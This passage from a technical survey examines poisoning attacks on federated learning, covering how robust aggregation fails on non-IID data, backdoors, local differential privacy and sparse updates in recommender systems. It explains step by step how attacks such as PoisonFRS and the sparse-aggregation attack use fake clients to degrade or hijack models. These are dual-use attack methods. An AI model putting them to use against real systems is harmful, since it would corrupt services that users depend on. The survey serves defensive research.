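Allouah and colleagues compared this theory with an experiment on MNIST in which each client held images of only one digit. Ten clients were honest, and between one and nine malicious ones reversed the signs of their updates. The server first averaged each update with its nearest neighbours and then applied the trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median or Krum. All four rules failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. This fits a breakdown point well below one half, but it does not prove that every rule would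 fail at that level. Allouah and colleagues note that known rules fall short of the best breakdown point the theory allows.

Training can avoid the minimum error if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data perfectly. All honest gradients then shrink to zero at the best model, so $G = 0$. Honest updates become more alike as training proceeds, and an attacker who keeps pushing the model away becomes easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the best model despite malicious clients, provided that $B^2$ and the malicious share are small enough. They consider such a perfect fit realistic for modern neural networks. This would not help the keyboard, because no single prediction fits users who complete the same phrase with different words.

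### Which defences failed on non-IID data

The broadest comparison is FLPoison, the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which tests 15 attacks against 17 defences. With two datasets, two training methods and both IID and non-IID data, this makes 2,040 combinations. For the non-IID data, the benchmark draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution. Smaller values of the distribution's parameter, usually called $\alpha$ or $\beta$, give more uneven mixes, and the benchmark sets it to 0.5.

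The table gives accuracy averaged over the benchmark's model-poisoning attacks, first on IID and then on non-IID data. For MNIST, clients send a single gradient per round, while for CIFAR-10 they train for several steps before sending an update. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the updates furthest out along it.

| Defence | MNIST, one step per round | CIFAR-10, several steps per round |
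| --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain averaging) | 71.2% → 47.0% | 63.5% → 56.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3% → 46.0% | 73.6% → 71.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% → 39.8% | 64.1% → 64.3% |
| Median | 91.9% → 52.3% | 71.7% → 71.0% |
| Norm clipping | 82.6% → 61.8% | 64.9% → 67.6% |
| Centered clipping | 73.2% → 46.8% | 67.3% → 64.1% |
| Bucketing (with Krum) | 52.1% → 26.4% | 54.3% → 44.7% |
| DnC | 95.1% → 66.1% | 76.5% → 75.4% |
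| FLAME | 94.4% → 55.0% | 75.3% → 68.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% → 88.3% | 72.7% → 70.8% |

On MNIST, the median, DnC and FLAME defenses worked well when client data was IID but failed when it was non-IID. The non-IID split alone explains little of this failure, since it lowered accuracy without an attack only from 96.9% to 93.7%. FLTrust still worked because it checks each update against the server's own clean data, so honest clients need not resemble one another. But many operators chose federated learning because they had no such data.

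FoolsGold, which expects honest clients to differ, also lost little in the MNIST column, falling from 85.1% to 81.1%. But when clients trained on MNIST for several steps per round, it fell from 73.4% to 41.5%.

Bucketing did worst in both columns, although it is meant to help with varied data. The benchmark combines it with Krum, and Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee for that combination holds only if fewer than a quarter of the groups contain a malicious client. In the benchmark, a quarter or more of the groups may have contained one.

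Attacks whose updates stay within the normal variation among honest clients' updates gained most from non-IID data. In the one-step MNIST tests, average accuracy under min-max fell from 87.2% on IID data to 27.6% on non-IID data, and under "A Little Is Enough" from 88.7% to 31.6%. An attack that sends random noise became weaker, with accuracy rising from 58.0% to 66.2%.

On CIFAR-10 with several steps per round, varied data made little difference to most defences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra local steps make malicious updates easier to detect, but accuracy under min-max still fell from 91.4% to 35.2% with several steps on MNIST, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The dataset or the network seems to matter more, though the benchmark doesn't separate the two.

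### Does varied data help or hinder backdoors?

Varied data can also hinder an attacker. In *Curse or Redemption?*, Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in models for handwriting, small photos and the sentiment of tweets. They made the data more varied by limiting how many classes each client could hold. As variation increased, the backdoor's typical success rate fell and the results became less predictable. They attribute this to honest clients with lopsided data, whose local models learn to rely heavily on a few features that drown out the trigger.

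The same paper found three ways for attackers to recover the lost ground:

- Malicious clients can save their poisoned examples for the last batch of local training, so that no later batch weakens the trigger's effect. This worked with poisoned examples making up only 0.2% of all training data.
- They can choose data whose mix of classes resembles the overall mix. When Zawad and colleagues misled the attackers about that mix, the average success rate fell from 80% to 46%.
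- They can hide among unusual honest clients. With varied data, some honest models resembled the global model less than the malicious ones did, so a filter based on similarity could reject the wrong clients.

Half the clients in each round of these experiments were malicious, a far larger share than an attacker could control in a network of phones. The results are better evidence of how varied data changes an attack than of how much damage a real attack would do.

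Zhang and colleagues found no clear overall effect of varied data on data poisoning. But their figures show a pattern when we separate defences that keep most updates from those that try to exclude malicious ones. The table gives success rates on MNIST, averaged over the benchmark's label-flipping and backdoor attacks, first on IID and then on non-IID data. SignGuard groups updates by the signs of their entries and keeps the largest group.

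| Defence | One step per round | Several steps per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain averaging) | 77.7% → 62.5% | 90.9% → 75.7% |
| Norm clipping | 78.0% → 65.0% | 91.0% → 68.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 74.7% → 58.4% | 82.7% → 60.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 11.8% → 44.4% | 19.0% → 54.6% |
| SignGuard | 10.0% → 54.9% | 26.0% → 43.6% |
| FLAME | 11.8% → 30.3% | 6.3% → 40.3% |

Under plain averaging and norm clipping, varied data made the attacks less successful, as in the first experiments of Zawad and colleagues. Under Multi-Krum, SignGuard and FLAME, it made the attacks more successful because malicious updates were harder to filter out, though they still succeeded less often than under plain averaging. Varied data therefore weakens both the backdoor and the filter, so whether it helps the attacker depends on the defence in use.

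An attack designed for a particular filter may not depend on varied data at all. The backdoor in *Bypassing Krum* (2026) succeeded at least 98% of the time on CIFAR-10 at three levels of variation (Dirichlet parameters of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3), while accuracy on clean images stayed between 88% and 91%. However, Raj P V and colleagues consider clean-label poisoning infeasible with non-IID data. This kind of attack alters the inputs but leaves their labels correct.

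### When plain averaging beats robust rules

If robust rules discard unusual honest clients, an operator might do better without them. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that this can happen when the attacker can only change labels.

The argument depends on how far a poisoned client can pull the model. A client that trains on wrong labels still computes a real gradient, which differs from the average honest gradient by at most some distance $A$. If a share $\delta$ of clients is poisoned, plain averaging moves the result by at most $\delta A$, and the squared error is at most $\delta^2 A^2$. The error of a robust rule depends instead on $\xi$, the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average, because the rule may discard that client. When honest clients have very different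 data, $\xi$ is about as large as $A$. Peng and colleagues derived these bounds for that case, leaving out constant factors:

| Rule | Order of the error | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 $\xi^2$ | 0.09 $\xi^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 $\xi^2$ | 0.56 $\xi^2$ |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.02 $\xi^2$ | 9 $\xi^2$ |
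| Centered clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 0.1 $\xi^2$ | 0.3 $\xi^2$ |

FABA repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average. The paper also proves that no algorithm can have a worst-case error of a lower order than $\delta^2\xi^2$ here, so none can improve on plain averaging's worst-case error by more than a constant factor. Because the bounds omit constants, the numerical columns show how the bounds grow, not the errors to expect.

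In the experiments, one of ten clients flipped some or all of its MNIST labels. The table gives the accuracy of a small neural network when clients' data differed moderately (a Dirichlet parameter of 1) and extremely (0.01, where most clients have examples of little more than one or two digits). LFighter is a defence against label flipping that groups the clients' gradients and discards the smaller, denser group.

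| Rule | Moderate, no flips | Moderate, all flipped | Extreme, no flips | Extreme, 40% flipped | Extreme, all flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 94.4% | 94.2% | 94.6% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| Centered clipping | 93.6% | 94.0% | 91.6% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| FABA | 93.9% | 94.1% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 77.3% |
| LFighter | 93.6% | 94.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 81.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 94.0% | 92.7% | 80.1% | 78.6% | 72.6% |

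Plain averaging was best in all three columns for extreme variation, but it had most of its lead before the malicious client flipped any labels. The trimmed mean was already 14.5 points behind because it discarded honest clients. Flipping all the malicious client's labels then lowered plain averaging's score by 9.5 points and the trimmed mean's by 7.5, so averaging's lead did not come from resisting the attack better.

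Plain averaging's advantage is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. When the malicious client flipped all its labels, averaging was best only at the most extreme variation in client data. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.03, which still divides the data very unevenly, LFighter reached 94.0% and averaging reached 83.1%.

The proof also assumes that poisoned clients follow the training instructions. The limit $A$ does not apply to a client that writes its own update, and one such client can make a plain average take any value. An operator can therefore rely on averaging only if it is confident that attackers can reach the data but not the training software. Norm clipping is a compromise that caps every client's influence without excluding any, but it also lost about 20 points on non-IID MNIST in the benchmark.

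### Noise added for privacy

Honest updates can also differ because clients add noise to them. Under local differential privacy, each client randomises what it sends so that even the server learns little about any single training example. Formally, a randomising method $\mathcal{M}$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x) = y] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x') = y]$$

for every output $y$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one example. A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy and more noise.

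The noise that clients add increases the differences between honest updates that a robust rule must tolerate. Suppose a parameter's honest values have a standard deviation of 0.1 across clients, and each client adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The total standard deviation is then √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32, so an attack that can shift the parameter by one standard deviation can move it about three times as far as it could without the noise.

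*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on three protocols of this kind. The effect is easy to calculate for one of them, LDP-FL. For each parameter, a client may send only one of two values, $c + rk$ or $c - rk$, where $k = (e^{\epsilon}+1)/(e^{\epsilon}-1)$ and the server sets the centre $c$ and the range $r$. The client chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the true parameter.

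Let $c = 0$, $r = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, so that the permitted values are about +2.16 and −2.16. An honest client whose parameter is 0.1 sends +2.16 with a probability of 52.3% and −2.16 otherwise. A malicious client can send −2.16 every time. That value isn't suspicious, because honest clients send it almost half the time, but it cancels the average contribution of about 22 honest clients. With stronger privacy, at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the values are about ±20 and one malicious client cancels about 200 honest ones. If clients sent their parameters without noise and the server limited them to between −1 and 1, a malicious client would cancel only 10.

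In Wang and colleagues' attack on LDP-FL, the malicious client trains its model to increase the loss, then sends the upper value for every parameter above $c$ and the lower value for the rest. In the other two protocols, honest clients clip their gradients and add noise during training, and a malicious client that can bypass the privacy software skips both steps.

Wang and colleagues point out that noise also hinders the attacker, who has to allow for it when designing a malicious update because it obscures the true ones. LDP-FL's two permitted values also rule out the huge updates that model replacement needs. Versions of Wang and colleagues' attack designed to evade Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean still substantially degraded the global model.

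Privacy limits make such damage harder to repair. Each training round uses up part of a client's privacy budget, the total information the client may reveal. If an attack ruins the model after honest clients have used up their budgets, the operator cannot easily retrain it with their data.

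## Parameters that few honest clients update

A malicious client's weight in the average for a parameter depends on how many other clients update that parameter. In an image classifier, every client's training changes nearly every parameter, so one malicious client among 100 has 1% of the weight throughout the model. In a recommender system, each item has its own embedding, and a client has a useful update for that embedding only if it trained on the item. If three honest clients and one malicious client send updates for an obscure film, the malicious client has 25% of the weight on that film, even though it is 1% of all clients.

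*Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhongjian Zhang, Mengmei Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls aggregation dense if every client can produce a useful update for every parameter, and sparse if, for at least one parameter, only some clients can. Language models also have parameters that only some clients can usefully update, since few people type any given rare word.

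Some features, such as particular films or products, can occur on far more clients than others. *Federated Submodel Optimization for Hot and Cold Data Features* (Ding, Niu and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a set of film ratings from 6,040 people, the most common feature occurred on 4,331 times as many clients as the rarest.

### How the server counts clients that send nothing

Suppose that, out of 100 clients, three honest ones each send +0.1 for one parameter of a film's embedding. Each malicious client sends −0.5, and the rest send nothing. The result depends on how the server treats the missing updates.

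| Rule | No malicious clients | One | Four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | +0.3 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| Average over all 100 clients | +0.003 | −0.002 | −0.017 |
| Average over clients that sent an update | +0.1 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| Median over all 100 clients, with missing updates as zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median over clients that sent an update | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

The recommenders attacked in *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (Jun Zhang, Huan Li and colleagues, 2025) sum client updates by default. Summing makes the parameters of popular items change quickly. A film with 90 honest clients would move by 9.0, thirty times as far as the obscure film, and an attacker would need to send −9.0 to stop it, compared with −0.3 for the obscure film.

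Averaging over all 100 clients divides each of these totals by 100. This shrinks the malicious and honest contributions equally, so −0.3 still cancels the honest one. Averaging over all clients also makes learning about tail items very slow. Ding and colleagues point out that if only 1% of clients hold an item, its embedding is learned at a hundredth of the speed of one that every client holds.

They correct this by multiplying the average update for each parameter $m$ by

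$$\frac{N}{n_m}$$

where $N$ is the number of clients and $n_m$ is the number that hold the parameter. The expected result is the average over only those clients. On shopping logs from 49,023 Alibaba users, the corrected method reached a target ranking quality in 610 rounds, while ordinary federated averaging had not reached it after 5,000. The gain was smaller for a simple model of film ratings, which needed 100 rounds instead of 170.

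An operator therefore has good reason to average over only the clients that sent an update, but this enlarges malicious updates too. If the server clips updates to a length of $M$, one malicious client can move the obscure film's embedding by up to $M/100$ when the server averages over all 100 clients, and by up to $M/4$ when it averages over the four that sent an update. For a film that all 100 clients update, the limit is $M/100$ either way.

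Taking the median over all clients stops the attacker completely, but it also prevents the film's parameters from being trained, because most clients' values for them are zero. Zhongjian Zhang and colleagues therefore apply robust rules to each item separately and count only the clients that sent an update for it. The obscure film's parameters then train normally despite one malicious client, but four can choose the result. The server must also see which items each client updated, and *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* notes that such partial updates can expose what users do.

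Some servers also give more weight to clients that report more interactions (purchases, ratings or clicks). The survey describes an attack, UA-FedRec, in which malicious clients report fake interactions to gain weight. If the three honest clients report 50 interactions each and the malicious one reports 850, its weight on the obscure film rises from 25% to 85%.

### When malicious updates outnumber honest ones

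Counting updates separately for each item gives each item its own limit on how many malicious clients it can withstand. Suppose an item receives $d$ honest updates and $\tilde n$ malicious ones, and the server's rule has a breakdown point of $\alpha$. The rule stops giving any guarantee when

$$\frac{\tilde n}{d+\tilde n} > \alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d < \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\tilde n$$

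The median's breakdown point is one half, so it can fail on any item with fewer honest updates than malicious ones. A trimmed mean that drops 10% of values at each end can fail on any item with fewer than nine honest updates per malicious one.

A better rule for combining one round's updates would not solve this. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) similarly argues that when the server happens to select mostly malicious clients, it cannot reliably identify the honest updates using only that round's updates, whatever rule it applies.

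Jun Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of an item's updates that an attacker can expect to control. If a share $\tilde p$ of all clients is malicious, a share $p_j$ of honest clients trains on item $j$, and every malicious client sends an update for it, the malicious share of the item's updates is

$$\frac{\tilde p}{(1-\tilde p)\,p_j+\tilde p}$$

| Honest clients that train on the item | 0.1% of clients malicious | 1% malicious | 5% malicious |
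| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 9.2% | 34.5% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 50.3% | 84.0% |
| 0.1% | 50.0% | 91.0% | 98.1% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic share of malicious clients for data poisoning on phones. Even at that share, the attacker would send half of all updates for an item that one honest client in a thousand trains on.

How many items this affects depends on how popularity is distributed. Zhongjian Zhang and colleagues assume a power law, in which the probability that an item has $x$ interactions is $Cx^{-\beta}$. The constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger $\beta$ means that popular items are rarer. Integrating from $x$ upwards gives the share of items with more than $x$ interactions:

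$$\Pr(X > x) = \frac{C}{\beta-1}\,x^{1-\beta}$$

Let $d^* = \tilde n\,(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, the limit on $d$ derived above. The attacker can break every item with fewer interactions than this, and their share of all items is

$$1-\Pr(X > d^*) = 1-\frac{C\,(d^*)^{1-\beta}}{\beta-1}$$

The main example is a dataset from the video-game shop Steam, with 114,713 interactions between 3,753 users and 5,134 games. To make up about 5% of all clients, an attacker must add 197 accounts (197 / (3,753 + 197) ≈ 4.99%). If the server combines updates by taking their median, the attacker can then control the result for any game with fewer than 197 honest updates. About 97% of the games have fewer than 200 interactions, and the average game has 22.

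The 97% comes from counting games, but a power law with $\beta$ of about 1.66 would give the same figure if the least popular games have one interaction each. With that $\beta$, reducing the malicious share from 5% to 1% (37 accounts) would lower the share of exposed games only to about 91%, because 37 accounts still outnumber the users of most games.

### The sparse-aggregation attack

Zhongjian Zhang and colleagues designed an untargeted attack that exploits this weakness. They called it Spattack, but an unrelated subgroup attack has the same name, so "the sparse-aggregation attack" is clearer. Its four versions differ in what the attacker knows and how many items each malicious client may update.

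If the attacker knows the honest updates to an item's embedding, it adds them up, reverses the sign and divides the result equally among the malicious clients. Under plain averaging, the honest and malicious updates cancel out and the embedding stops changing. If the attacker doesn't know the honest updates, every malicious client sends the same random numbers.

Each malicious client updates every item in the unrestricted versions. In the restricted versions, it updates no more items than the most active honest client. The attacker picks these items at random, favouring popular ones, which need more malicious updates to break.

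The experiments used the Steam dataset and two sets of film ratings, MovieLens-100K (943 users and 1,682 films) and MovieLens-1M (6,040 users and 3,706 films). For each honest user, the researchers held back the latest item and had the model rank it among 100 items that the user had not interacted with. They measured recommendation quality by the hit ratio, the share of users whose held-back item ranked in the top ten. Random ranking would give about 10%.

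The table shows hit ratios under plain averaging with 3% of clients malicious.

| Attack | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Steam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.5% | 46.3% | 69.3% |
| Label flipping | 40.8% | 46.3% | 64.3% |
| "A Little Is Enough" | 41.2% | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Fang's attack | 29.2% | 39.8% | 6.2% |
| Random numbers, restricted | 21.6% | 21.4% | 8.3% |
| Random numbers, all items | 16.0% | 19.4% | 3.2% |
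| Reversed updates, restricted | 10.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% |
| Reversed updates, all items | 9.4% | 16.8% | 12.9% |

These figures are the paper's raw scores rather than its printed percentage changes, some of which don't match the scores. For example, the paper lists label flipping on MovieLens-100K as a 2% loss, although the hit ratio rose slightly. The paper's claim that the new attack significantly outperforms earlier ones is true on both MovieLens datasets, but on Steam, Fang's attack did more damage than three of the new attack's four versions.

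Random numbers did more damage than reversed updates on Steam, probably because reversed updates only stop the model from learning. A model that has learned nothing ranks items more or less at random, but random numbers can make its rankings worse than that. In another test, where the attack began after the model had partly trained, reversed updates prevented further improvement, while random numbers destroyed what the model had already learned.

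However, results under plain averaging provide little evidence about sparse aggregation. On MovieLens-100K, a single malicious client that knew the honest updates lowered the hit ratio from 40.5% to 10.0%, but Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single client can also break a plain average when every client updates every parameter. Robust aggregation rules provide a better test because they should withstand a small share of malicious clients when aggregation is dense.

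### Results under the median and norm clipping

If the explanation is right, the median should fail once the number of malicious clients approaches the number of honest updates for a typical item. The table shows the hit ratio for each number of malicious clients when the attacker knew the honest updates and attacked every item.

| Dataset | Average interactions per item | 1% malicious | 3% malicious | 5% malicious |
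| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens-100K | 59 | 9 clients, 35.1% | 29 clients, 27.3% | 49 clients, 7.3% |
| MovieLens-1M | 270 | 61 clients, 44.2% | 186 clients, 8.4% | 317 clients, 9.2% |
| Steam | 22 | 37 clients, 23.2% | 116 clients, 7.9% | 197 clients, 5.7% |

The results fit this pattern. On Steam, 37 malicious clients already outnumbered the average game's users, and the hit ratio was low at the smallest share tested. On MovieLens-1M, 61 malicious clients had little effect, but 186 ruined the model, even though they were still somewhat fewer than the average film's honest updates. One reason is that a few very popular films raise the average, so a typical film receives fewer honest updates. Another is that honest updates differ, so an attacker can shift the median without having a majority.

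The median lowers the hit ratio on Steam even without an attack. The paper's percentage changes imply a hit ratio of about 50%, compared with 69% under plain averaging.

The next table compares the median with norm clipping for all four versions of the attack when 5% of clients are malicious. Each cell gives the hit ratio under the median, then under norm clipping.

| Attack | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Steam |
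| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed updates, all items | 7.3%, 10.2% | 9.2%, 21.0% | 5.7%, 13.0% |
| Reversed updates, restricted | 20.7%, 24.2% | 9.0%, 27.9% | 5.0%, 13.6% |
| Random numbers, all items | 36.4%, 36.6% | 8.9%, 43.3% | 5.5%, 4.4% |
| Random numbers, restricted | 37.3%, 36.9% | 22.4%, 43.7% | 7.9%, 16.3% |

Norm clipping did better than the median in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and the difference was largest on MovieLens-1M. Under clipping, honest updates affect the model even on items where malicious clients have a majority. Clipping is particularly effective against the random numbers, which the researchers drew with a standard deviation of 1 for each of the embedding's 32 entries. These updates typically have a length of √32, or about 5.7, so the server can shorten them considerably.

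Reversed updates can be much smaller than the honest updates they cancel. If three honest clients each send +0.1 for a parameter, 197 malicious clients can cancel the total by sending −0.0015 each, which is too small for clipping to affect.

On Steam, norm clipping failed against every version of the attack. The trimmed mean and Krum did no better than the median when attackers sent reversed updates for every item. Under that attack, both had hit ratios below 10% on all three datasets when 5% of clients were malicious.

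The attack also sharply reduced the performance of FedGNN, a recommender that passes embeddings through a neural network rather than simply multiplying two of them. All clients help train that network, but the attacker needed to send false updates only for the item embeddings.

### How realistic is the 97% figure?

The 97% figure is for an attack in which each of the 197 malicious clients sends an update for nearly every game in the shop. An average honest client has interacted with only 31 of the 5,134 games, so a server that counts the games in each client's update could easily notice a client with thousands.

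The restricted attacks avoid this. With 1% of clients malicious, the median's hit ratio on Steam was 46.0% under restricted reversed updates and 23.2% under unrestricted ones. At 3%, the restriction no longer helped, and the hit ratio fell to 6.0%.

But the restriction is loose, because it lets every malicious client be as active as the most active honest one. If the server instead limited malicious clients to the honest average of about 31 games, the 197 accounts could send about 6,000 updates in total. The attacker needs 11 updates to gain a majority on a game with ten honest users, so it could take over about 550 such games, or roughly a tenth of the shop. A strict limit would therefore prevent most of the damage from an untargeted attack. It would do little against an attacker who wants to promote a single game, because each account needs to update only that game.

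A limit would also affect honest users with unusually long histories. The server cannot easily check whether a client has interacted with the items it updates, because federated learning is meant to keep that information private.

The share of items exposed also overstates the share of recommendations at risk. The 3% of games with more than 200 interactions each, about 154 games, account for at least 30,800 of the 114,713 interactions, or 27%. A model that still learned about those games would remain useful to many people, although it would recommend obscure games poorly.

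Finally, the calculation counts only items that users have interacted with, but clients usually also train on some unused items as examples of what to rank lower. According to the survey, some systems send updates for such items to hide what the user really did. If each client added one randomly chosen unused item for every used one, each game on Steam would receive about 22 more honest updates, which hardly matters against 197 malicious ones. On MovieLens-100K, where the average user has rated 106 of the 1,682 films, nearly 7% of honest clients would send an update even for a film that nobody had rated.

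The number of honest updates may also explain why the median sometimes protects unpopular items. Jun Zhang and colleagues argue that it cannot, but they set the malicious share in their formula to 50%. At 5%, honest updates are in the majority if at least 5.3% of honest clients train on the item. In their test of item promotion on MovieLens-100K, 5% of clients were malicious and the training data included one unused item for each used one. The median reduced the share of users who saw the promoted films from 93% to zero, and norm clipping reduced it to 0.1%. However, both defences failed completely when the recommender used a neural network to combine the embeddings, so the number of honest updates cannot be the whole explanation.

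### Defences for individual items

Zhongjian Zhang and colleagues leave designing a robust rule for tail items to future work. Item-level defences proposed by others mostly address promotion, and they change the embeddings rather than try to identify malicious updates.

Jun Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who finds popular items by watching which embeddings change most from round to round, then uses those embeddings to imitate popular items or to estimate users' tastes. Their defence adds two terms to the training loss of honest clients. One makes popular and unpopular items harder to tell apart, and the other makes the embeddings of popular items less like those of users. With this defence, at most 1.3% of users saw the promoted films under any of the three attacks tested. The hit ratio for ordinary recommendations fell by at most about two percentage points.

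*Robust federated contrastive recommender system against targeted model poisoning attack* starts from contrastive learning, a training method that spreads embeddings out more evenly. This improved the use of sparse data but made items easier to promote, because a promoted item could more easily move close to popular ones. To prevent this, the paper adds a term that keeps items of different popularity apart.

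The survey describes a defence called UNION, which uses contrastive learning to spread item embeddings evenly. This counters an untargeted attack that makes items indistinguishable by collapsing their embeddings into a few clusters. An operator that used UNION alone might therefore become more vulnerable to attacks that promote particular items.

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Sequential Recommendation with Sparse and Poisoned Data* (Nguyen, 2026) proposes a server-side defence called FORTRESS. After ordinary averaging, the server pushes suspicious or little-seen items away from popular ones and keeps the embeddings around popular items close together. This does not require an honest majority among the clients updating each item. However, a new product that is genuinely becoming popular may look like one promoted by attackers, and the server would then hold it back.

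Sparse aggregation also occurs outside recommender systems when clients save bandwidth by sending only their largest changes. *Sparsification Under Siege* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) reports that existing defences such as the median, trimmed mean and Krum become ineffective in this setting. The paper's defence, FLARE, first scores each pair of clients by dividing the number of parameters that both sent by the number that at least one sent. Two clients that each send 100 parameters and have 50 in common score 50/150, or 0.33. The server excludes clients whose average score is unusually low. It then looks for groups of clients whose changes have suspiciously similar signs.

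The first check works because honest clients in the experiments chose many of the same parameters, even with non-IID data. It would work poorly for a shop, because honest customers buy different things and those with unusual tastes would get the lowest scores. The second check could detect the version of the sparse-aggregation attack in which all malicious clients send identical random numbers. But an attacker could try to evade it by varying them, as the fake hospitals did to get past FoolsGold.

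## Promoting chosen items in recommender systems

A seller who poisons a recommender system wants it to keep working well but recommend one extra product to as many people as possible. That product is often new or obscure, which means that few honest clients update its embedding and a handful of malicious clients can have a large share of the influence on it.

### How a federated recommender scores an item

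The simplest federated recommenders score an item by multiplying the user's embedding by the item's:

$$\hat{x}_{ij} = \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the embedding of user $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the embedding of item $j$. Each phone keeps its owner's embedding and history of purchases or ratings private. The server holds the item embeddings and sends them to every client it selects. Some recommenders replace the multiplication with a neural network, which all clients train together. The phone scores every item its owner has not yet used and recommends the $K$ items with the highest scores.

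To train the model, the phone pairs each item its owner has used with a randomly drawn item that the owner has not. A common loss is

$$L_i = -\sum_{(p,n)} \ln \sigma(\hat{x}_{ip} - \hat{x}_{in})$$

where $p$ is the used item, $n$ is the unused one, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as used items score further above unused ones. The phone adjusts its owner's embedding itself and sends the server only the changes to the item embeddings.

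The table shows what happens to three users when an attacker moves one item's embedding from (0.1, −0.2) to (1.2, 1).

| User's embedding | Score of a popular film (1, 0.8) | Target's score before | Target's score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 2.8 | 0 | 3.4 |
| (1, 2) | 2.6 | −0.3 | 3.2 |
| (1, −2) | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

The attacker has moved the target above the popular film for two of the three users by changing two shared numbers, without accessing the users' phones. The user with embedding (1, −2) has the opposite tastes, so the same change lowers the target's score for that user.

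A user's score for an item rises fastest when the item's embedding moves in the direction of the user's own. If attackers knew every user's embedding, they could push the target item's embedding towards the average user's. But these embeddings never leave users' phones, so some attackers copy the embeddings of popular items instead, and others estimate the users' own.

### Copying popular items

A popular item's embedding already points in a direction that gives it high scores with most users. PipAttack (2021) relies on this. The attacker knows how popular each item is and trains a classifier to predict popularity from an embedding. The malicious clients then change the target item's embedding until the classifier predicts that it is highly popular.

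In tests reported in *FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022), PipAttack needed many malicious clients and did visible damage. When 10% of clients were malicious on MovieLens-1M, the target film appeared in the top five recommendations for 95% of users. But the hit ratio for ordinary recommendations fell from 59% to 44%, although PipAttack was meant to preserve their quality.

Yin, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users*, introduced PoisonFRS, which needs no popularity figures, no user data and no knowledge of the aggregation rule. It uses only the item embeddings that the server sends out:

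1. The fake clients wait until round 50 of 300, by which time the item embeddings reflect users' tastes fairly well.
2. They average all the item embeddings. Most items are unpopular, so the average should resemble an unpopular item. The attacker assumes that the $k$ items with the lowest inner product with this average are popular.
3. They average the embeddings of those $k$ items and multiply the result by $\lambda$ to get a destination for the target:

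$$\mathbf{v}'_t = \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{popular}} \mathbf{v}_i$$

4. In each later round, every fake client sends the difference between this destination and the target's current embedding.

The experiments used $k = 5$ and $\lambda = 10$. Suppose the attacker finds only two popular films, with embeddings (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Their average is (0.9, 0.9), and multiplying it by 10 gives the destination, (9, 9). There, the target scores 27 with the users at (2, 1) and (1, 2), about ten times as much as either popular film, and −9 with the user at (1, −2). Without the multiplication, the target would score only about as high as the popular films, and Yin and colleagues found that few users saw it in that case.

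Each fake client also sends updates for 59 other "filler" items. These updates make the account look more like a real user's and are meant to hold the filler items at their round-50 embeddings, so that honest training does not lift them above the target. The paper's formula for these updates has the wrong sign, probably a misprint, and would push the items further from those embeddings. The number of filler items hardly affected the results.

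### How few accounts PoisonFRS needs

Yin and colleagues tested the attack on games from Steam, business reviews from Yelp, and two large sets of film ratings, MovieLens-10M and MovieLens-20M. They always targeted the item with the fewest ratings, which had a hit ratio of zero without an attack. The table gives the share of eligible users who had that item among their top five recommendations, first under plain averaging and then under the median.

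| Dataset | Honest users | 0.03% fake | 0.05% fake | 0.1% fake | 0.5% fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam | 3,753 | 98%, 98% | 99%, 98% | 99%, 99% | 99%, 99% |
| Yelp | 14,575 | 72%, 71% | 73%, 70% | 76%, 72% | 77%, 79% |
| MovieLens-10M | 69,878 | 99%, 38% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 99% |
| MovieLens-20M | 138,493 | 99%, 99% | 99%, 99% | 99%, 99% | 99%, 99% |

On Steam, a single account, about 0.03% of users, put the least-rated game in the shop among the top five recommendations for nearly every user.

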